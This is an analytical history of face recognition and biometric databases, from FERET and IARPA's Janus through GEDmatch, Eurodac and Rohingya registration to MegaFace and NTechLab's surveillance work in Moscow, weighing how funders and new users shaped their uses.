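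Photographers held 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. At each sitting they took 5 to 11 pictures of a person, two from the front with different expressions and the others from various angles through to profile. Sometimes they asked people to put on their glasses or pull back their hair. They photographed some people again later, a few of them after more than two years. The collection grew to 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. The government gave researchers about a third of the sets and held back the rest for testing.

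For the third and largest test, which began in September 1996, each team ran its program on its own computers, supervised by an examiner. The program received 3,323 pictures of "known" faces and 3,816 to identify, all under random names, and had to give a similarity score for every pair, more than 12 million in all. From these scores, the examiners could work out how the program would have done with any group of people as the gallery. Teams had three days to finish, a limit meant to encourage methods that could go into "operational, fieldable systems".

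Results improved quickly on the easiest task, matching two frontal pictures from the same sitting. The best fully automatic program ranked the right person first 78 per cent of the time in August 1994, with a gallery of 317 people, and 95 per cent in March 1997, with a gallery of 1,196. Pictures from different days were much harder to match. A program from the University of Southern California stayed at 57 to 58 per cent on these between March 1995 and March 1997.

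FERET ranked face recognition systems on a common set of pictures. A dozen papers that each report 95 per cent accuracy on different pictures are of little use to a police force or passport office. At least one company, Excalibur, took the 1996 test alongside the universities, and after the programme ended the government used the same method to test commercial products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, now distributes the pictures to researchers. Its *color FERET Database* page still lists the counterdrug programme as sponsor. More than 460 research groups have used the collection.

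Eigenfaces also became a product, sold by Viisage, a Massachusetts company that licensed the method from MIT. In January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, used Viisage's software to compare people entering the Super Bowl with a gallery of known offenders. The method was meant for telling apart the members of one family, and Turk thought it poorly suited to finding strangers in a stadium crowd, calling its ability to cope with thousands of faces "questionable at best".

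### From vendor tests to Janus

In 2002 NIST and its military partners tested ten commercial systems on 121,589 pictures of 37,437 people. *Facial Recognition Study Released* reported that the best one verified 90 per cent of people indoors while wrongly accepting 1 per cent of impostors. At the same threshold, a search for a stranger's face in a gallery of 1,000 people would produce about ten false matches.

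After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies realised that they had few fingerprints of terrorists, which renewed their support for identifying people by face, according to Lara Ballard, a former Homeland Security official, in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026). An agency can get a photograph of someone it has never arrested, but such photographs are seldom as good as the FERET images, for which volunteers had sat still for a photographer.

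The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Janus programme from 2014 to 2020 to try to close that gap. Much of what the public knows about Janus comes from internal documents that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained by suing the FBI. They describe "truly unconstrained" face recognition for street cameras, drones and police body cameras, according to Gizmodo's *The FBI Tested New Facial Recognition Software on Subways and Street Corners* (2023). In some cases, researchers believed the software could pick out people from up to 1,000 metres away. The programme's manager said in 2019 that it was "scaling to support millions of subjects", as quoted from the Washington Post in The Daily BS's *Pentagon, FBI Collaborated on AI, Facial Recognition Tech for Federal Agencies* (2023).

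FBI scientists and leading academic researchers worked together on the Janus software. Common Dreams' *ACLU Obtains Docs Detailing FBI, Pentagon Development of Facial Recognition Tech* reports that Janus became part of Horus, a search tool used by several federal agencies. The news site ForkLog places Horus in a counterterrorism support office of the Defense Department. The transfer is good evidence of whom the research was for, but weaker evidence of what the agencies could do with it, because researchers' belief that the software could work at a given range doesn't show that it would do so on a busy street.

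In 2017 IARPA also held a contest with NIST to find out how well companies could recognise faces "in the wild", and the Russian firm NTechLab won a prize. The programme manager, Chris Boehnen, suggested that governments might use such software to process passports, identify criminals in security footage or log people in to their accounts, according to Security Solutions Today's *Russian, Chinese Companies Win Intel Community's Face Recognition Tech Contest* (2017). Of these uses, only identifying criminals in footage requires recognising people who haven't agreed to look at a camera.

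### Did the funders set the problem?

Most of this research was never neutral. It's less clear what difference the agencies' money made. They may have decided what counted as progress in face recognition, or they may only have sped up research that would have happened anyway.

The case for the first view rests on how researchers measured success. Bledsoe measured the length of the short list. Thirty years later, FERET measured how often the right person was among the top *n* matches because, as Phillips and colleagues explain, this shows how many pictures someone would have to examine. Both measures suit an investigator with many photographs to search. Arbitron, by contrast, needed a system that gave an answer every two seconds for a handful of people who sat still, faced the screen and had no reason to hide. Turk noted that this was unlike the typical biometrics problem that drove much of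 the field.

The choice of task also affected which program ranked higher. In the March 1997 tests, the University of Southern California's program did better overall at identification than the University of Maryland's, but worse at verification. In a companion article, Phillips (1998) and three co-authors acknowledged a direct connection between the problem, the images and the test protocol. Whoever pays for the images and the test therefore strongly influences which methods look promising, even to researchers who never take the agency's money.

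But FERET scored both tasks and its pictures were posed, so it can't be evidence that the government was pushing the field toward recognising people at a distance without their cooperation. There are hints of that aim in Bledsoe's 1964 report, which dealt with varied angles and lighting, but it became the main goal only with Janus.

Much of the history supports the second view. Goldstein, Harmon and Lesk (1972), in *Man-Machine Interaction in Human-Face Identification*, described a system at Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, that used a person's description of a photograph to narrow down a population of 255 faces. Takeo Kanade automated every step of face recognition in a 1973 doctoral thesis at Kyoto University. Hessler (2019), in *Peoplemeter Technologies and the Biometric Turn in Audience Measurement*, shows that several ratings firms were competing to develop automatic audience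 meters, including face scanners, in the 1980s and early 1990s. Bledsoe's secret work can't have sped up the public field much, since so little of it was published.

So computers would have learned to recognise faces without the CIA or the Defense Department. They would probably have learned to cope with unposed pictures too, because people want to sort their holiday photographs. The funder's influence is much easier to see in the goal of identifying a pedestrian a kilometre away, because it's hard to see why a ratings firm or someone sorting photographs would need to do that. It is also easier to see in the test, since Arbitron had no reason to photograph 1,199 people, hide most of the pictures and let its rivals compete on them.

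FERET may have mattered most to people who never thought about its sponsor. A graduate student who downloaded the pictures in 1998 and got a better score at matching photos of the same person taken a year apart had made progress on an interesting scientific problem, how to recognise a face as it ages. Police face the same problem when they match a suspect to an old mug shot.

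## 1985 to 2026: DNA and fingerprint databases opened to new users

Police can use existing matching methods to search DNA and fingerprint collections that others built for different purposes. Since the 1980s, police forces and governments have gained access to several large collections of this kind. Most of the people in them had given their data for other reasons, such as to apply for asylum or find distant relatives.

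### From medical genetics to police databases

In 1984 Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the University of Leicester, was looking for markers that would help researchers trace inherited diseases. Some stretches of human DNA repeat a short sequence many times, and the number of repeats varies widely between people. Jeffreys compared these repeats in DNA from a laboratory technician and her parents. They appeared as a pattern that he calls a "fuzzy bar code" in the interview *The Eureka Moment*. Each person had a different pattern, and the technician had inherited hers from her parents.

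Jeffreys thought of using DNA in police work on the first day. When he suggested at a departmental seminar that it could help catch rapists, about a third of the audience laughed. He had foreseen the technology's main use about ten years before Britain had a national DNA database, so his case doesn't fit Collingridge's dilemma, in which nobody can foresee a technology's uses early on.

The first real case for DNA fingerprinting was a 1985 immigration dispute. A boy born in Britain had joined his father in Ghana, then returned alone to live with his mother. Officials suspected that he was a different child, perhaps the woman's nephew. The father was unavailable, so Jeffreys worked out much of the father's DNA pattern from the boy's brother and two sisters, whose parentage nobody disputed. The parts of the boy's pattern that had not come from the father matched the mother's, and the government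 let him stay. Within a few months, the technique had settled other immigration and paternity disputes, according to *Why Should a Genome Be Protected?*, a review of genetic privacy. *DNA fingerprinting in forensics* notes that biologists also adopted it for conservation work.

These tests compared people whom officials could already name. Finding an unknown offender was much harder. In 1986 police in Leicestershire were investigating the rape and murder of two teenage girls. A 17-year-old had confessed to one of the murders, but Jeffreys's test cleared him. With no suspect left, the police tested more than 4,000 local men. The murderer, Colin Pitchfork, persuaded a colleague to give blood in his place, and police caught him only after someone overheard the colleague talking about it. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* points out that police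 lacked a database at the time.

Jeffreys's bar codes were hard to file and compare. Laboratories replaced them with a simpler measurement, the number of repeats at a few fixed sites in the DNA. This gives each person a short list of numbers that a computer can search for. The numbers made DNA profiles easy to file, as Henry's fraction had done for fingerprints. Britain opened its national database in 1995, and the FBI linked the American state databases in 1998.

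At first, British police had to destroy the DNA profiles of people acquitted in court. In 2001 Parliament let police keep them, and from 2004 police could take DNA from almost anyone they arrested. Both changes required new rules for an existing database but no new science.

### Finding people through their relatives

Police databases mostly hold records of people the police have already arrested, but the genealogy website GEDmatch reached a different population. Curtis Rogers, a retired businessman and amateur genealogist, founded it with a retired engineer in 2010. *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One* explains that the site helps family historians who have tested with different companies. A customer of one testing company normally can't search another's database, but anyone can upload a DNA file to GEDmatch and look for relatives among all its users. Police could also search this combined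 collection with a free account.

The Golden State Killer committed murders and rapes in California between 1974 and 1986. In 2018 investigators uploaded a profile from crime-scene DNA to a DNA database and found partial matches with distant relatives, as *Ethics as Lived Practice* recounts. The search led to Joseph James DeAngelo, who was 72.

1. A laboratory reads between 600,000 and a million sites in the crime-scene DNA, the range given in *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*.
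2. The website looks for users who share long, unbroken stretches of DNA with the unknown person. Two people rarely share such a stretch unless they inherited it from the same ancestor.
3. The total length of the shared stretches gives a rough idea of how closely the two are related.
4. A genealogist traces the matching users' families back to the shared ancestors, then forward to their living descendants, using public records and social media. Age, sex and place of residence rule most of the descendants out.
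5. Police collect DNA that the remaining suspect has thrown away, for example on a cup, and compare it directly with the crime-scene sample.

A police profile can't support this kind of search. From one *n*th cousin up to a shared ancestor and down to the other cousin takes 2*n* + 2 generations, and each generation halves the expected share of DNA. Cousins usually have two ancestors in common, a couple, so on average they share

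2 × (½)^(2*n* + 2) = (½)^(2*n* + 1).

First cousins share on average 12.5 per cent of their DNA through their common ancestors, second cousins 3.1 per cent, and third cousins, who share great-great-grandparents, 0.8 per cent. In a test of 600,000 sites, 0.8 per cent is about 4,700 sites, in a few long stretches. A standard American police profile has 20 sites, so third cousins would on average share less than one of them through their common ancestors, and nobody could tell that match from a coincidence. Police can find parents or siblings through their own databases, but *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* puts the reach of genealogy searches at relatives of the third to ninth degree.

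People have many distant cousins, so a small database can expose most of a population. Let *p* be the share of the population in the database and *k* the number of a person's relatives who are close enough for the site to detect. If relatives join independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them is in the database is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a person has 200 detectable relatives, a number chosen for illustration, a database covering 0.5 per cent of the population has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. At 2 per cent coverage, the chance is 98 per cent. The same formula gives the chance of a false match when police search a large gallery of faces.

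In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) studied 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60 per cent of searches for someone of European descent would find a third cousin or closer. Once a database covers 2 per cent of a population, a search would find such a relative for nearly anyone in that population, according to Lab Manager's *Crime and Privacy*. The researchers also calculated that basic facts about a suspect could narrow the search to 16 or 17 people, according to an Associated Press story reposted by the Swedish Finn Historical Society as *DNA websites cast broad net for identifying people*. They tested the method by identifying an anonymous woman whose DNA data was online.

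The 60 per cent figure doesn't apply to everyone, because most users of these sites are of European descent. It is also a rate of useful matches, which don't always lead to solved cases because a genealogist may fail to complete the family tree.

### What opt-in changed at GEDmatch

After DeAngelo's arrest, GEDmatch allowed police to search for murderers and rapists. In 2019 it made an exception for Utah police investigating an assault, and many users objected. On 18 May 2019 the site excluded every account from police searches by default, so police could search only the profiles of users who opted in.

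This closed more than a million profiles to police, while about 50,000 users initially agreed to searches, according to PBS's *Use of online DNA databases by law enforcement leads to backlash*. Five months later, police could search about 180,000 profiles, or 15 per cent of the original number, BuzzFeed reported. In the illustration above, a cut of that size would reduce the chance of finding a relative from 63 to 14 per cent. Florida's genealogy unit, which had helped solve four cases the previous year, had no new results in those five months. One unit's lack of results is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the calculated drop in matches.

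Rogers said the aim was to strengthen genetic genealogy by easing privacy concerns, not to handicap the police. Police could now search far fewer people, but Science News' *Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients' data from police* reported that GEDmatch had at the same time added robbery and aggravated assault to the crimes for which police could search.

FamilyTreeDNA, a testing company, instead let police search its users' DNA profiles unless they opted out. *New DOJ Policy Gives Genealogy Website Users Weak Privacy Protections*, a law journal article, objected that customers had joined under a policy that barred police and could easily miss an email about the change. Requiring users to opt in answers this objection only for the users themselves, because a user who agrees to police searches also makes it possible for police to find third cousins who have never taken a test and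 may never have heard of the site.

A stricter default from the start might not have protected DeAngelo. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2020 that investigators had also searched FamilyTreeDNA and MyHeritage, another testing company, without telling the public. As of 2025, GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA were the only consumer databases that permitted police searches, and American police had used the technique to help identify hundreds of offenders and unidentified dead people, according to *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention*.

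### Eurodac: asylum seekers' fingerprints

Unlike GEDmatch's users, who chose to join, asylum seekers in Europe have no choice about being in Eurodac, the European Union's asylum fingerprint database, which opened in 2003. Its original purpose was to help apply the Dublin Convention, an agreement on which European country must examine each asylum claim. Officials search an applicant's fingerprints against the database to see whether the person has already applied in another country or crossed the EU's outer border irregularly.

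The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) opened the Eurodac fingerprint database to national police and Europol, the EU's police agency, from July 2015. Its preamble calls this "a change of the original purpose" and an interference with the right to private life. In Koops's account, function creep goes unacknowledged, so Eurodac in 2013 is not a clean example, because legislators knowingly changed the purpose and said so in the regulation.

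They also set strict conditions. Police had to search their own fingerprint files first, then those of other member states and the EU's visa database. They could search Eurodac only in a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime, with reasonable grounds to think a search would help. A separate verifying authority had to approve the request, though in an emergency it could check afterwards. Once a country had granted someone asylum, police could search that person's record for three more years. After that, the system would return no match even when there was one.

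Police used this access rarely. *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, reports 1,103 police searches for the year, about one in a thousand of the fingerprint sets that authorities sent. About three-quarters of the searches used marks from a crime scene or an object, which Henry's ten-finger index could not have handled. National police made 362 of the searches, which produced 35 matches. Of the 7.1 million records in the database, 1.6 million were blocked to police. The conditions on access probably kept the number of searches down, although police may also have found what they needed in their own files.

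In 2024 the EU replaced this law with a much broader one, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358*. It lists ten purposes for Eurodac, including controlling irregular immigration, supporting visa and travel checks, and producing statistics. Its preamble describes police access as only "a further development to the original purpose". This milder wording is closer to what Koops means by creep, because it makes the break of 2013 sound like another step in the same direction.

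| | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 14 | 6 |
| Main data | fingerprints, sex, dates and places | also names, facial images and copies of identity documents |
| Storage for asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years |
| Storage after an irregular border crossing | 18 months | 5 years |
| Storage for people found staying illegally | none, search only | 5 years |
| What police can search with | fingerprints | fingerprints, names and other personal details; faces once matching starts |
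| Police access to recognised refugees' records | 3 years after asylum | until the record expires |

The verifying authority and the limit to specific cases of serious crime remain. But police no longer have to search elsewhere first if a shared EU identity database shows that Eurodac has a record of the person. The three-year limit on searching refugees' records has also been removed.

The new law took effect and the new system started on 12 June 2026, according to eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation*. The system stores facial images and connects to other EU databases through shared search and matching services. Two French companies, Idemia and Sopra Steria, had won the contract for the matching service five years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*. Some member states were more prepared than others, the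 same outlet reported in *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*.

The law requires a study by June 2027 of how accurate and feasible it is to search the database by face, including for children. Face searches are to start within a year of the study's completion. Until then, officials can see a stored face only after a fingerprint match. By the time the study is finished, the system will have been collecting the pictures for up to a year.

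### Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh

The 2024 law generally forbids European authorities to pass Eurodac data to governments outside the EU, but they may do so to identify people they want to send back. Data on refugees in Bangladesh went to the government they had fled.

Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled mass killings and persecution in Myanmar from 2016 onwards. In 2018 Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency began jointly registering them, taking fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Refugees received a "Smart Card" that they needed for food, health care and other aid. Bangladesh also used the data to prepare lists for Myanmar, so officials there could decide who might return. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh sent at least 830,000 names with biometric and other details between 2018 and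 2021, and Myanmar reportedly agreed to accept about 42,000 people.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said that agency staff had told them to register to get aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. The other said he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. One man found the box for sharing ticked "yes" on his receipt, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Later, 21 of the refugees learned that they were on lists that Myanmar had approved, and all 21 hid in other camps because they feared being sent back. At the time of the report, Bangladesh had not forced any of them to return.

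UNHCR denied wrongdoing in a June 2021 statement. It said that staff had asked every family a separate question about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed the answer at least twice and explained that refusing would not affect aid. It also said the exercise mattered because most Rohingya had no papers, and proof of where they had lived could support their right to go home one day.

Twenty-four people are too few to show what happened to hundreds of thousands, and the agency may well have asked many families properly. But the English receipt is hard to reconcile with careful explanation. In November 2018, an agency official also told Reuters that the registration was "not linked to repatriation", though the agency later said Reuters had left out the context. Staff acknowledged that they had not carried out the full data protection assessment that the agency's policy requires before such transfers.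 In its handbook, the agency also warns against combining registration for aid with registration for return, because refugees may think they need one to get the other.

Bangladesh and the agency signed their data-sharing agreement in January 2018, before the joint registration began. The registration was meant to support both aid and return from the start, unlike older databases that were given a new use years later. The dispute is over whether the refugees knew about both purposes.

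### What the Taliban inherited in Afghanistan

The American military collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs in Afghanistan to find insurgents and bomb-makers. It also collected them from Afghans who worked with its forces. When the Afghan government fell in August 2021, The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized some of the handheld devices used to collect this data. It was unclear how much data the devices held or whether the Taliban could read it.

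The Afghan government's own databases may have been more dangerous. In MIT Technology Review, the journalists Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori described a personnel and pay system with about half a million records on soldiers and police. The United States had paid for it, largely to stop corrupt commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of the recruit's relatives and of the elders who had vouched for him. A number linked each record to the person's biometric file. Guo and Noori found no policy for deleting the data. The payroll system therefore contained much of what the Taliban would need to find former soldiers through their families.

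The Pentagon said that the United States had taken prudent steps to keep sensitive data from the Taliban and that the data was not at risk of misuse. In 2022 German security researchers bought one of the biometric devices on eBay for $68, which cast some doubt on the Pentagon's control of them. They found names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people on it, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The Pentagon said it could not confirm that the data was genuine without examining it, and asked for the device back.

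It is unclear how far the Taliban have used these systems to hunt people. They had other ways to find former soldiers, including neighbours and paper files. But anyone judging the risk in 2021 could have known about 2016 reports in Afghan media that Taliban fighters near Kunduz had stopped buses and checked passengers' fingerprints to look for members of the security forces.

### Which limits held

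New users got access in different ways. Legislatures changed the law for Eurodac and the British DNA database, GEDmatch's owners changed its terms of use, and the Taliban gained access without anyone's permission. Long storage mattered in most of these cases, though not for the Rohingya, whose data began to reach Myanmar soon after registration. Central storage mattered in all of them, which is why the designers of some pandemic contact-tracing apps kept records on people's own phones.

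Deleting records gave the firmest protection. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA of people it had arrested but not convicted. One of the two applicants was 11 when he was arrested, and was later acquitted. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the authorities removed about 1.7 million profiles from the database. A later government could reverse the change, but it would have to collect those people's DNA again.

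Eurodac's block on refugees' records was easier to undo. It worked as promised while the 2013 law was in force, but the records stayed in the system, so legislators could reopen them to police without collecting new fingerprints.

In July 2019, weeks after GEDmatch introduced its opt-in setting, a Florida judge signed a warrant that let a detective search the whole database, including users who had not opted in. The site complied within a day, according to the New York Times. A year later, hackers reset users' privacy settings and left every profile open to police searches for about three hours. Ancestry, a much larger testing company, also received a warrant for its DNA database in 2019, from a Pennsylvania court, but it challenged the warrant and handed over no data.

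## 2007 to 2026: from public face datasets to police face search

No single organisation controls the photographs on the web, whereas police who want to search someone else's DNA or fingerprint database have to deal with whoever runs it. From 2007, university researchers collected thousands, and later millions, of web photographs to test face recognition programs. Companies then used similar photographs and methods to build search tools for police. NTechLab, a Moscow firm, makes software that recognises people on city cameras. Clearview AI, an American firm, lets police search billions of pictures copied from websites.

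### Labeled Faces in the Wild

FERET's 1,199 people had posed for their photographs. A program that does well on such pictures may fail on a snapshot taken in bad light with the head turned. In 2007 Gary Huang and three colleagues, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs that were not taken for face recognition. They ran a face detector over pictures from Yahoo News and kept the faces it found. *Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild* (2022) gives the total as 13,233 images of 5,749 people.

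The stated aim of Labeled Faces in the Wild was to study face recognition in uncontrolled conditions. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) reports that its creators had one task in mind, verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and that the US National Science Foundation paid for the work. The dataset therefore counts as neutral-purpose research, unlike FERET.

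Other groups soon copied the approach. *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers test face recognition, describes a "flurry" of datasets taken from Google image searches and YouTube, many collected without the consent of the people shown. Some groups in those years also built test sets from mock or real surveillance cameras.

### How a program learns to tell faces apart

Turk and Pentland's eigenfaces method described a face by a few weights, which a computer could calculate with a fixed procedure. Modern programs use a neural network, which has millions of adjustable numbers and learns from examples how to turn a face into an embedding. Google's FaceNet, described in 2015, learned from groups of three photographs.

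1. Take two photographs of one person, Anna, and one of somebody else, Ben.
2. Let the network calculate an embedding for each.
3. Measure the distance from Anna's first photograph to her second, *d*(same), and from her first photograph to Ben's, *d*(different).
4. Calculate a penalty, where *m* is a safety margin: max(0, *d*(same)² − *d*(different)² + *m*).
5. Adjust the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeat with millions of other groups of three.

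FaceNet's embeddings have 128 numbers, but an invented example with two shows how the penalty works. Suppose the untrained network puts Anna's first photograph at (0.6, 0.8), her second at (1, 0) and Ben's at (0.8, 0.6). The squared distances are 0.80 between Anna's two photographs and 0.08 between Anna's first and Ben's, so the network wrongly places Anna's first photograph closer to Ben's than to her own second. With a margin of 0.2, the penalty is 0.80 − 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.92. Later in training, Anna's second photograph has moved to (0.8, 0.6) and Ben's to (0, 1). The squared distances are now 0.08 and 0.40. The sum is −0.12, which counts as a penalty of zero, so training makes no adjustment for these three photographs.

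Other developers train a network to name everyone in the training set and then discard the naming step. With either method, the network learns to tell apart people who were not in the training set, so Anna's photographs help it to recognise strangers even if nobody ever searches for Anna.

Training a face recognition network takes several photographs of each person, because the network has to learn what stays the same from one to the next. Celebrities are useful for this because the web has so many pictures of them. The gallery that police search can work with one photograph of each person, but it has to include the people they want to identify.

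### MegaFace and the arithmetic of scale

By 2015 Labeled Faces in the Wild had become too easy. Eleven methods had scored above 99 per cent, better than people did on the same pictures. The standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which show two different people. The top method scored 99.77 per cent, getting about 14 pairs wrong, and five pairs were mislabelled.

At the University of Washington, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues set a much harder test in *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015). They wanted a million faces. Because there aren't that many celebrities, they used 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, posted under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Their program cycled through about 500,000 Flickr users, taking the first photograph from each that had a large enough face, then the second, and so on. If a photograph showed several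 people, the program took all their faces, because they were almost certainly different people. The result was 1,027,060 photographs of about 690,000 people.

Tags on the photographs included "instagram" and "wedding". The photographer had chosen the licence, but a guest in the background of a wedding photograph had not agreed to anything.

At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search produces about 1.3 false matches among the 13,000 pictures of Labeled Faces in the Wild, but about 100 among a million faces. To keep false matches to about one in the larger gallery, a developer has to cut the rate to 1 in a million. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues considered only rates of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million meaningful for a gallery of this size. The Labeled Faces in the Wild test couldn't measure rates that low because it had only 3,000 pairs of different people. A program that wrongly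 matches 1 pair in 10,000 would make 0.3 mistakes on average, and a program ten times better would make 0.03, so both would most likely make none.

For the main MegaFace test, the team added one photograph of a celebrity to photographs of up to a million strangers, then searched for it with another photograph of the same person. They used 50 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, which makes 196,000 possible searches. The score was the share of searches that ranked the right face first. Programs that had scored above 95 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild scored between 35 and 75 per cent with a million strangers included.

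Even this test was easier than a police search, because the gallery always contained the right face. When police search for someone who isn't in the gallery, the closest face belongs to a stranger who looks similar, and the main MegaFace score doesn't cover that case.

### From MegaFace to Moscow's cameras

NTechLab, founded in 2015, came first on the celebrity photographs that year. It found the right face 73.3 per cent of the time, against 70.5 per cent for Google's FaceNet, which had trained on more than 25 times as many pictures. But only five groups met the deadline, and on a second set, which showed each person at different ages, Google beat NTechLab by 74.6 to 52.7 per cent.

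NTechLab's first well-known product was FindFace, an app that let people photograph a stranger and find that person's profile on VKontakte, the Russian equivalent of Facebook. The company promoted it in a video as a revolution in dating. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in the same video, co-founder Artem Kukharenko said it would be interesting to make the software work with CCTV cameras, because this "would make our cities significantly safer". One founder was therefore already thinking about surveillance while the company was marketing the app for dating, so the move toward surveillance was not an accident of the market.

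NTechLab's next success was in IARPA's 2017 contest. NIST's *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017* describes tests of 41 programs from 16 developers. In one test, the programs had to search galleries of up to 691,000 portraits to identify faces from surveillance video. Biometric Update's *Ntechlab wins two categories at Face Recognition Prize Challenge* reports that NTechLab won for identification speed and verification accuracy, and came second to the Chinese company Yitu in identification accuracy. The prizes came to $25,000.

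Moscow had connected more than 3,000 cameras to a live face recognition system by September 2017, when the contest was just ending, so the prize can't have started the city's programme. Cameras in the underground followed in 2018. By September 2020 all of Moscow's CCTV cameras, about 175,000 of them, had live face recognition, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) gives these figures.

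NTechLab's system had a large trial at the 2018 football World Cup, where it monitored 1.8 million visitors in stadiums and other venues and compared them with databases of criminals and "other persons of interest". That year Rostec, the state defence group, became a part-owner of NTechLab. In 2020 NTechLab announced a $15 million investment from a Russian state fund and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor.

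NTechLab was one of several suppliers. State contracts from 2022 also list software from two other Russian firms, VisionLabs and Tevian, and from Synesis, a Belarusian company. Outsiders usually can't tell which company's software picked out a particular person.

### What the cameras did to protesters

In March 2023 Reuters published a review of more than 2,000 Moscow court cases. Masri reported in *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reports that in most cases that relied on surveillance, police identified protesters with footage from the city's technology department, but that only several court papers mention a face recognition algorithm directly. Some describe a comparison with passport photographs. Defendants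 appealed 153 guilty verdicts, and about 90 per cent of the appeals failed.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian police began stopping people before they could protest. The Russian rights group OVD-Info counted at least 141 such detentions that year. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the underground, including a man on his way to the theatre with his wife and children. Twenty-eight said they had understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them. Police held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them.

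A live system of this kind compares every passer-by with a list of wanted people. If the list has 1,000 names, a million passengers go by each day and the false match rate is 1 in a million, the software makes a billion comparisons a day and raises about 1,000 false alarms. But the system seems to have correctly recognised the people Reuters interviewed, so a more accurate program would not have helped them. All were critics of the Kremlin, and most had protested before.

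NTechLab told Reuters that the Moscow underground had not used its technology since 2022. It would not discuss the rest of the city because of a non-disclosure agreement, and its spokesman pointed out that customers run the software themselves. The claim about the underground may be true, as a system called Sfera uses VisionLabs technology there, but most of the protest cases that Reuters reviewed were from 2021, before the period the company's claim covers. The point that customers run the software is a form of the neutral-tool argument, which is harder to accept from a company partly owned by a state defence group.

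The European Court of Human Rights ruled on one of the earlier arrests. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, a messaging service, identified him and arrested him at an underground station a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not giving the advance notice that Russian law requires for a one-person protest using a "quickly (de)assembled object". The cardboard figure counted as such an object because it had a prop to hold it up.

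Glukhin couldn't prove that police had used face recognition, since Russian law didn't require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how they identified him so quickly and the Russian government had not explicitly denied it, according to the Court's summary of the ruling (2023). In July 2023 the Court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It objected to police using the technology both to identify him from the Telegram pictures and to locate him on the underground, according to the Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia*. The Court also called for detailed rules and strong safeguards wherever police use face recognition, and even stronger safeguards for live use.

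Russia had left the Council of Europe, the Court's parent body, in 2022 and had stopped answering the Court's letters. The ruling doesn't seem to have slowed the system. NTechLab's chief executive said in October 2023 that it was operating in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021. Leaked budget papers show that the presidential administration planned to spend at least 11.2 billion roubles (about €111 million) on video surveillance between 2024 and 2026, partly to check individuals for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior". OVD-Info found 19 cases in which police had used face recognition to arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in March 2024. NTechLab's software went into use in the Krasnodar region in September 2026 to search for criminals, according to CNews' *Отечественные нейросети NtechLab усилят безопасность на Кубани* (2026).

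Kukharenko and other early founders have left the company and signed a petition against the war. They no longer own shares, and Kukharenko says the company has forbidden employees to speak to them.

### What the benchmark contributed

NTechLab trained its winning program on a private collection of 18.4 million photographs of 200,000 people, none of them from MegaFace. The MegaFace photographs served as the crowd of strangers in the test and would have been poor training material because few people appeared more than once. The university planned to release a separate training set in 2016.

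Public photographs probably helped NTechLab get started. The company also entered a smaller version of its program, trained on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. Those figures exactly match CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of celebrity pictures, although the MegaFace paper lists the company's data as private. The smaller version scored 58.2 per cent, behind two university teams. If the photographs were the public ones, a newcomer could get quite far with public data but needed its own to beat Google.

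It also needed people to label pictures. Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh did small paid tasks for NTechLab or Tevian through Toloka, an online labour platform, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024). They knew little about what the tasks were for. One worker in India was worried to learn that he might have contributed to political surveillance.

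Labeled Faces in the Wild had tested verification, but MegaFace gave developers a new target, finding one person among a million. NIST had already tested searches of 1.6 million people by 2010, but with posed pictures such as visa photographs and mugshots. MegaFace combined that scale with ordinary snapshots and let any company enter, even a new one.

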